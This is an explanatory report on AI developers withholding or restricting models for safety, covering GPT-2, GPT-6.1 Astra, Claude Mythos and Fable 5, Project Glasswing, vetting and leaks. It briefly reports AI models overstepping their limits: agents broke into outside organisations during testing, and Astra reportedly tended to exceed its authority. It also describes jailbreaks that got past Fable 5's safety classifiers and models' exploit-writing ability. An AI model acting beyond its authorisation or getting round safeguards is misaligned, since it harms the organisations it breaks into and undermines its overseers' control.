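# Withholding AI models from the public as a safety strategy

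## What a company can withhold, and how to judge the decision

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, usually run them on computers they control and give customers access through a website, an app or a programming interface. They can then watch how people use a model, refuse some requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Other developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download this "open-weight" model and run it without asking permission.

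A restriction is any decision by a developer to limit who can use a model, what the model will do for them, or what it can access. OpenAI cited safety when it initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and again when it kept a far more capable system, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public in September 2026.

Companies and newspapers use the same few words, such as "pause" and "delay", for very different restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions at once on 30 November 2026, and news reports differed on which one would last six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to a model's public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* applied them to the early training of the next model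 and described the pause on general release as a separate step.

### Kinds of restriction

A developer can withhold information about a model without restricting access to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, allows the company to redact or summarise published test results to protect safety. The same clause allows redaction to protect intellectual property, so readers may not know why a result was redacted.

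A company can release a model to the public but block certain functions for most users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with hacking. Other safeguards that limit the uses of a released model include trained refusals and account checks.

In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to users it has chosen or vetted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and only partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, received it. A staged release starts with a weaker version or a small group and widens in steps. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 releases followed that order,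 with Mythos going to an exclusive group first and Fable, which had more filters, going to everyone later.

Withholding, in the strict sense, means not releasing a finished model to the public, either temporarily or permanently. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The developer's staff and software can still use a withheld model. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that one unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

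A company can withdraw a model that people already have. This works if the model is on the company's own computers, but largely fails if it is open-weight. Distributors eventually pulled the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but copies still circulate widely, as Shakeel Hashim noted in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

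Developers can also restrict a model long before they consider releasing it. They can isolate it from outside systems, keep outside testers away from it, or stop training it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI has also paused training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports both pauses.

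### Three routes to harm

A restriction reduces harm only if it impedes the cause of that harm. In its framework, OpenAI distinguishes between harm from malicious users and harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something their developers did not intend. Competition between developers is a third source of harm.

Misuse is the familiar route to harm, in which a model helps a person who wants to do damage. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted a group with links to Iran that tried to use Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces. A company can block this route by keeping the model away from such people or making it refuse them.

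On the second route, the model acts harmfully without being asked to. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into outside organisations; KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* has a dated list. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. All of these incidents happened during testing, where a decision about public release has no effect.

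Release can also speed up rivals. It proves that something is possible, gives competitors outputs to study and pressures them to respond. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, according to Transformer, and Hashim argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek, by releasing a strong model with no published safety tests, had strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other two routes, because alarm inside a company doesn't show that it went on to release an unsafe product. But OpenAI's policy does allow a competitor's release to affect its safeguards. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the other developer.

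The table shows how far each restriction blocks each route, assuming that the company carries it out as described.

| Restriction | People misuse the model | The model itself acts harmfully | Release speeds up rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding findings | Partly | No | Partly |
| Blocking functions | Largely, until someone finds a way round | Partly | No |
| Staged release | For a time | For a time, outside the company | Delays it |
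| Limited release | Largely | Partly; partners remain exposed | Partly |
| Withdrawal | Yes if hosted, no if open-weight | Outside the company only, if hosted | No |
| Internal use only | Yes, barring theft and insiders | Outside the company only | Partly |
| Isolation from outside systems | Little | Yes, while the isolation holds | No |
| Stopping training | Only for models not yet trained | Only for models not yet trained | Partly |

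The entries for rivals are rarely better than "partly" because a company that publicly withholds a model reveals to its competitors that such a model can exist. Restricting a model to internal use protects well against misuse but poorly against a model that oversteps its instructions, since the model can still reach the company's own networks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For example, GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly tended to exceed its authority, and withholding it protected OpenAI's customers from that defect but not OpenAI itself.

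### Capability thresholds

Some restrictions follow from a rule the company wrote in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's own policy, at which stricter measures apply. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

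A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and without human help, it can find previously unknown software vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by running automated tests, with scores set in advance, on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It adds expert investigation when it sees a need, and treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before it goes to outside users,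 and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The 2025 text was stricter for a model rated Critical. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work on the model wherever security fell short of its new requirements. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, it released the model with protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026), including broader refusals for users it flags as high risk.

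Astra crossed the highest threshold, and OpenAI released it to the public 27 days after the first warning. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place, and its leadership judges whether it does. In the middle of those 27 days, the company also said it would revise the framework. A published threshold is somewhat useful because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with it, but the company can change the threshold.

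### Five questions

Neither the name of a restriction nor the threshold behind it settles whether the decision reduces harm. Five questions do most of that work:

1. Which route to harm does the restriction block?
2. How much better is it than release with safeguards?
3. How long does the block last?
4. What does it cost in defence, learning and scrutiny?
5. What condition ends it?

A developer that decides against withholding a model can usually release it with safeguards, so withholding should be compared with a safeguarded release. OpenAI's framework lists three things a developer might show about malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these is certain. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques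 people use to get round safeguards. The benefit of withholding is therefore the harm that would get past the safeguards, minus the harm people could already do with other tools. This difference is the marginal risk, and it approaches zero if a freely downloadable model can do the same job.

Rivals limit how long most blocks can last. Amodei estimates, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. His figures are rough, since he runs one of the companies and a narrow lead supports his argument that six weeks is a large concession. Even a short block can be worthwhile if someone uses the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which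 AI may favour those who repair software over those who attack it.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks during that window. A model that helps criminals find vulnerabilities can also help hospitals and banks find their own, so a restriction that shuts out criminals can shut out hospitals and banks too. The developer loses what it would have learned from real use, and outside researchers lose the chance to check its claims. Safeguards also have drawbacks. For example, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

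Companies have been vaguest about what would end a restriction. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Amodei said that Anthropic's delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In both cases, the company decides whether its own condition has been met. A stronger condition would name something an outsider could verify, such as a test result or the repair of specific vulnerabilities. The news reports on GPT-6.1 Astra disagreed even about whether the restriction was temporary. Beaumont called it a delay, while CBS News called it a choice not to release.

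### The suspension of June 2026

A government can also order a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an export-control directive, which a US official attributed to the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An export rule could apply to people inside the country because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export".

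The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, led to the order. The model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was small, because in its tests less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter contained no specific details that would counter it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process,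 but argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

The suspension is therefore not evidence about voluntary restraint. Anthropic had chosen to release Fable 5 with safeguards, and Amodei had resisted requests to pull it voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cited. The five questions still apply to what the government did. The government was trying to prevent misuse, but it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who means harm. In practice, it also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence.

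Access returned in steps, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

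Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Those commitments let officials examine such a model and its safeguards before the public does, but Anthropic did not promise them a veto over its release.

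## Does withholding a model prevent misuse?

The argument that withholding a model prevents misuse has five premises:

1. The model adds marginal risk.
2. Some of the people who would get the model would misuse it.
3. Safeguards short of withholding would not stop them.
4. They cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere.
5. The restriction holds, so the model does not reach them anyway.

Withholding a model prevents harm equal to N × f × d × r, where N is the number of people who want to misuse it, f is the fraction of them who would get past the safeguards on a public release, d is the harm each of those people would do beyond what they could do with the best alternative, and r is the fraction of those people the restriction keeps out. If any factor is close to zero, so is the benefit. Nobody can measure all four factors for a real model, but there is some evidence on each, and the oldest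 comes from OpenAI's GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and the fear of automated disinformation

When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the others because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and flood social media with automated abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

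OpenAI expected larger models to write more convincingly, so it planned to study each size before releasing the next. Meanwhile, it made agreements with four research organisations to study the model's possible misuse, its biases and ways of detecting its text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) described what OpenAI and its partners had learned by the time the full model came out. Most of its authors worked for OpenAI, so they were partly judging their own employer's decision.

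There was good reason to take GPT-2 seriously. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written as continuations of a real *New York Times* article. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article. But the researchers had picked the three or four most readable stories out of every 20, so a propagandist would have needed someone to do the same. When the researchers repeated the study with automated selection, the two largest versions differed less in credibility than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. The 774-million version, which OpenAI had released by August, was therefore almost as credible as the largest version, which it was still withholding.

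Detection worked fairly well against people who made no effort to avoid it. OpenAI built a classifier that recognised text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, though short passages were harder. A simpler detector caught 83% to 85% of GPT-2's text under one common setting, but its accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. An abuser could also train the model further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology.

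OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It divided potential abusers into unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. On public forums it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people in them showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could easily miss the best-funded groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

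While OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, outsiders built their own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the model and released a smaller version, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

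The mass disinformation that OpenAI feared did not appear during those nine months, but this is weak evidence that withholding the full model prevented it, because OpenAI also found no significant misuse of the smaller versions it had released. Readers found the output of one of these nearly as credible as the full model's. More likely, few people wanted to use GPT-2 for disinformation, or it was still too much work to use, meaning that N or d in the product was small. The delay did give researchers time to build detectors, and it had fairly few drawbacks because OpenAI kept widening access.

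### What a model adds

Marginal risk has been hard to establish in biology, where the feared harm is greatest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 could use only the internet. All of them worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

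The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model.

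These figures are compatible with no benefit and with more than a doubling. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Another limit of the trial is the age of its models. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors of that kind. People have also become better at using AI. On the other hand, the researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain alone. Participants also used models without safety classifiers,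 so public versions might have helped them less. The trial gives little reason to have withheld a mid-2025 model from novices, but it is a poor guide to the risk from late-2026 models, or from trained biologists, who can recognise and correct wrong answers.

The evidence is much stronger in software. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes an experiment in which Anthropic asked two models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several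 hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed those flaws, but attackers routinely target people who haven't installed a fix, and faster exploit writing leaves those people less time to install it. In another Anthropic test, reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in Windows.

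Those are Anthropic's own results, but outside testing broadly agrees with them. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is less certain about the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities than in writing exploits. Anthropic's partners reported far more vulnerabilities once they had the model, but Anthropic had also given them up to $100 million in credits to use it, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Most of the demonstrated marginal risk therefore comes from the model's ability to write exploits.

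### Who would misuse it

Malicious users are already active in cybersecurity. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) assembled records of vulnerabilities published since January 2024 and found that attackers had exploited about 0.9% of them, or roughly 1,300, within two months of publication. This counts only the attacks that someone noticed and reported. Attackers may ignore the other 99% partly because writing an exploit takes skilled work. If so, a model that does this work cheaply would let them exploit more of the published vulnerabilities.

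Biology has no comparable record, and far fewer people have both the wish and the means to cause a mass-casualty event. The case for restriction there depends on a very small N and a very large d, and small errors in either estimate change the answer.

Withholding works best against unskilled attackers, who have fewer alternatives. A state-sponsored group has its own experts and may be able to steal a model or build one. Solaiman and colleagues judged such groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. Unskilled people are dangerous only if the model makes up for the skill they lack, which GPT-2 did not do but Mythos Preview apparently does. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious vulnerabilities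 overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning.

### Filters and reserved functions

Anthropic presented withholding Mythos Preview as a substitute for safeguards that did not yet exist. In the announcement Willison quotes, the company said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, but first had to get better at detecting and blocking their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model.

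Two months later, Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 can refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and that the user sees a message when the weaker model answers. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it would give more vetted users access to Mythos 5, but Axios reported that the company had no clear timeline.

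If the filters work, an attacker who opens a Fable 5 account gets about as much help with hacking as Opus 4.8 already offered, while everyone else gets the stronger model for ordinary work. Withholding Fable 5 would then have prevented only the harm done by people who got past the filters. The Amazon researchers' report showed that people could get past them, and Anthropic's stated success rate for its new classifier covers only the technique in that report. The filters also block some harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy".

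OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted its most advanced cyber functions. This extended an existing policy, reported by Axios in June, of giving unrestricted cyber access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including during long tasks, and that the company checks the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. But its safety overview does not give the rate at which jailbreaks still succeed, so readers cannot calculate f for Astra.

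Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that the public should not have access to the full abilities of one of their models. Anthropic withheld its whole model in April because it did not trust its filters, while OpenAI had enough trust in its filters to withhold only some functions in September. The benefit of withholding a model therefore depends heavily on how good its filters are, and the companies have better information about that than anyone else.

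### Vetting a million applicants

A developer that reserves functions for trusted users must decide whom to trust. Suppose one million people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

The check admits five malicious people. It also wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate applicants, which is 49,995 people. Only about one in 500 of the people it refuses is malicious. The developer could make the check stricter, so that it stops 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate ones. It would then admit one malicious person and refuse almost 200,000 legitimate ones.

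Withholding the model from everyone would keep out the five malicious people whom the original check would miss, but 949,905 legitimate users would also lose access. Whether that is worthwhile depends on d. It might be if each of the five could disable a hospital network, whereas five more spammers would be a nuisance.

The example makes vetting look too effective because it treats all malicious applicants as equally easy to catch. A well-funded group can apply through a real company with real employees, so the five who pass may be the most capable of the hundred. The example also leaves out monitoring. An approved user of a hosted model leaves a name and a record of requests, and the developer can close the account when it sees an attack in preparation. Vetting combined with monitoring should therefore prevent more misuse than vetting alone.

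When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it invited a few dozen organisations instead of vetting unknown applicants. Invited organisations are easier to check than open applications, but an invitation-only approach excludes nearly everyone by default.

### Can attackers get the same thing elsewhere?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of possible attack goals it reaches. Mosk quotes the results to show that organisations outside Glasswing had much weaker tools.

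CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes scores from CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult hacking puzzles. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model.

| Model | Access in June 2026 | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | 40.7 | 70.5 |
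| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4 | 39.3 |

On the puzzles, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview or slightly better. Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, and an average score understates its lead. *ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level, where an attacker can run any code, on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester on the forum LessWrong. The gap was narrower in a larger test that Mosk cites, which covered 898 flaws in several kinds of software. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120.

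CAISI tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their outer layer of safeguards turned off. The public gets GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with those safeguards on, so an attacker with an ordinary account who can't jailbreak GPT-5.5 should get less from it than its score of 40.7 suggests. GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards, and anyone who runs their own copy can remove any refusals. The best substitute for Mythos Preview available to an attacker in mid-2026 therefore scored between 21.4 and 40.7, depending on the attacker's skill at jailbreaking.

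Some security experts thought that Mythos Preview was nothing special. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI offers two explanations for results like this. Some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used tests so easy for both models that the scores could hardly differ.

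Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* challenged Anthropic more directly. His company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. He took two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

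Fort made the task easier for the models by choosing the code, and the LessWrong essay points out that his prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also contained a hint. The essay describes a counter-test in which Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None of them found either flaw. Small models also raised many false alarms. Fort showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and only one correctly judged it safe every time. Fort himself says that his experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own.

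Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides better evidence for Fort's view. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability. According to Fort, AISLE's system then found six more in the corrected code. So a skilled team with good software around a weaker model can sometimes match or beat Mythos Preview at finding flaws. But withholding a model is most likely to stop attackers who couldn't build such a system.

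Together, the tests support a limited version of the fourth premise. In the spring and early summer of 2026, attackers could get comparable help with finding flaws, particularly if they knew where to look, but not with writing the hardest exploits. The advantage in writing exploits is temporary because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. CAISI and its British counterpart have since found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, outperforms GLM-5.2 on cyber tests and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for only two weeks after finishing the model, while vetted partners tested it.

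### Leaks and unauthorised users

A restriction can also fail because the model leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved. Within about two weeks copies of the parameters were circulating online, and Meta could not recall them. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of Stable Diffusion before releasing the parameters, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

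The restriction on Mythos Preview failed on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, when a small group of outsiders began using it. They still had access when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Its members reportedly said they were motivated by curiosity. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

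David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen". He said that about 40 companies had the model and that thousands of people at those companies probably had access to it. He also claimed that China must have obtained it, but his only evidence was that a group of hobbyists had done so.

Each partner that a developer gives access to for defensive work makes the restriction less likely to hold, because anyone with access might let an outsider in. Suppose each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, independent of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 2,000 people, it is about 86%. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the chance of a leak rises with the number of people for any small risk per person.

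A leak does not always undo a restriction completely. The people who got into Mythos Preview used a copy on computers someone else controlled, so Anthropic could still look for them and cut them off, and millions of other people still had no access. A few unauthorised users weaken the restriction far less than a public release would, unless they are the attackers the company was most worried about. A leak of the parameters is much worse, because it effectively makes the model open-weight.

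## Does a limited release give defenders useful time?

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it expected attackers to gain similar abilities before long, because other developers would build comparable models and some might release them without safeguards. The case for a limited release is that if attackers will eventually get such a model, the people who can repair software should have it first, so that attackers find fewer flaws to exploit.

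A limited release gives defenders useful time only if they find vulnerabilities they would otherwise have missed and repair them before attackers have a comparable model. They also have to avoid helping attackers, which is difficult because a published fix reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed.

For a single vulnerability, the head start prevents harm only if

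search time + checking time + repair time + installation time < W,

where W is the window, the time until attackers get a comparable model. Suppose defenders need one week to find a flaw, three weeks to check and report it, two weeks to write a fix and four weeks to get users to install it. That makes ten weeks. If attackers have a comparable model after nine weeks, they can still use the flaw against people who haven't installed the fix. If it takes them four months, they are probably too late. A better model mainly shortens the search, and the other steps still depend largely on people.

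### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners besides Anthropic. They are the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Together they produce many of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and security products that other organisations depend on. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM joined in May.

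Anthropic gave its partners the model for defensive work. They could use it to search for vulnerabilities in their own products and in open-source software, test finished programs without seeing the code, and stage attacks on their own systems. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement, so their head start began in March.

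Anthropic's own searches suggested that Mythos Preview could find flaws older tools had missed. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The people who maintain the two programs had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

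On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 groups now had access and that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. On 6 October Anthropic announced a larger scheme with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and said that Glasswing's members would move into one of them.

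### More findings than fixes

In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the industry's scale. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot check the total because Anthropic withheld most of the partners' findings to avoid showing attackers where to look.

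There are more detailed figures for open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it could count the serious flaws at each stage:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security experts | 1,752 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The experts judged 1,587 of the 1,752 flaws to be real (90.6%), but only 1,094 to be both real and as serious as the model had estimated (62.4%). If the same share held for the rest, the scans would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The stages in the table overlap a little. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them bugs that nobody had checked, and these account for 175 of the 530 reports. Anthropic had also confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

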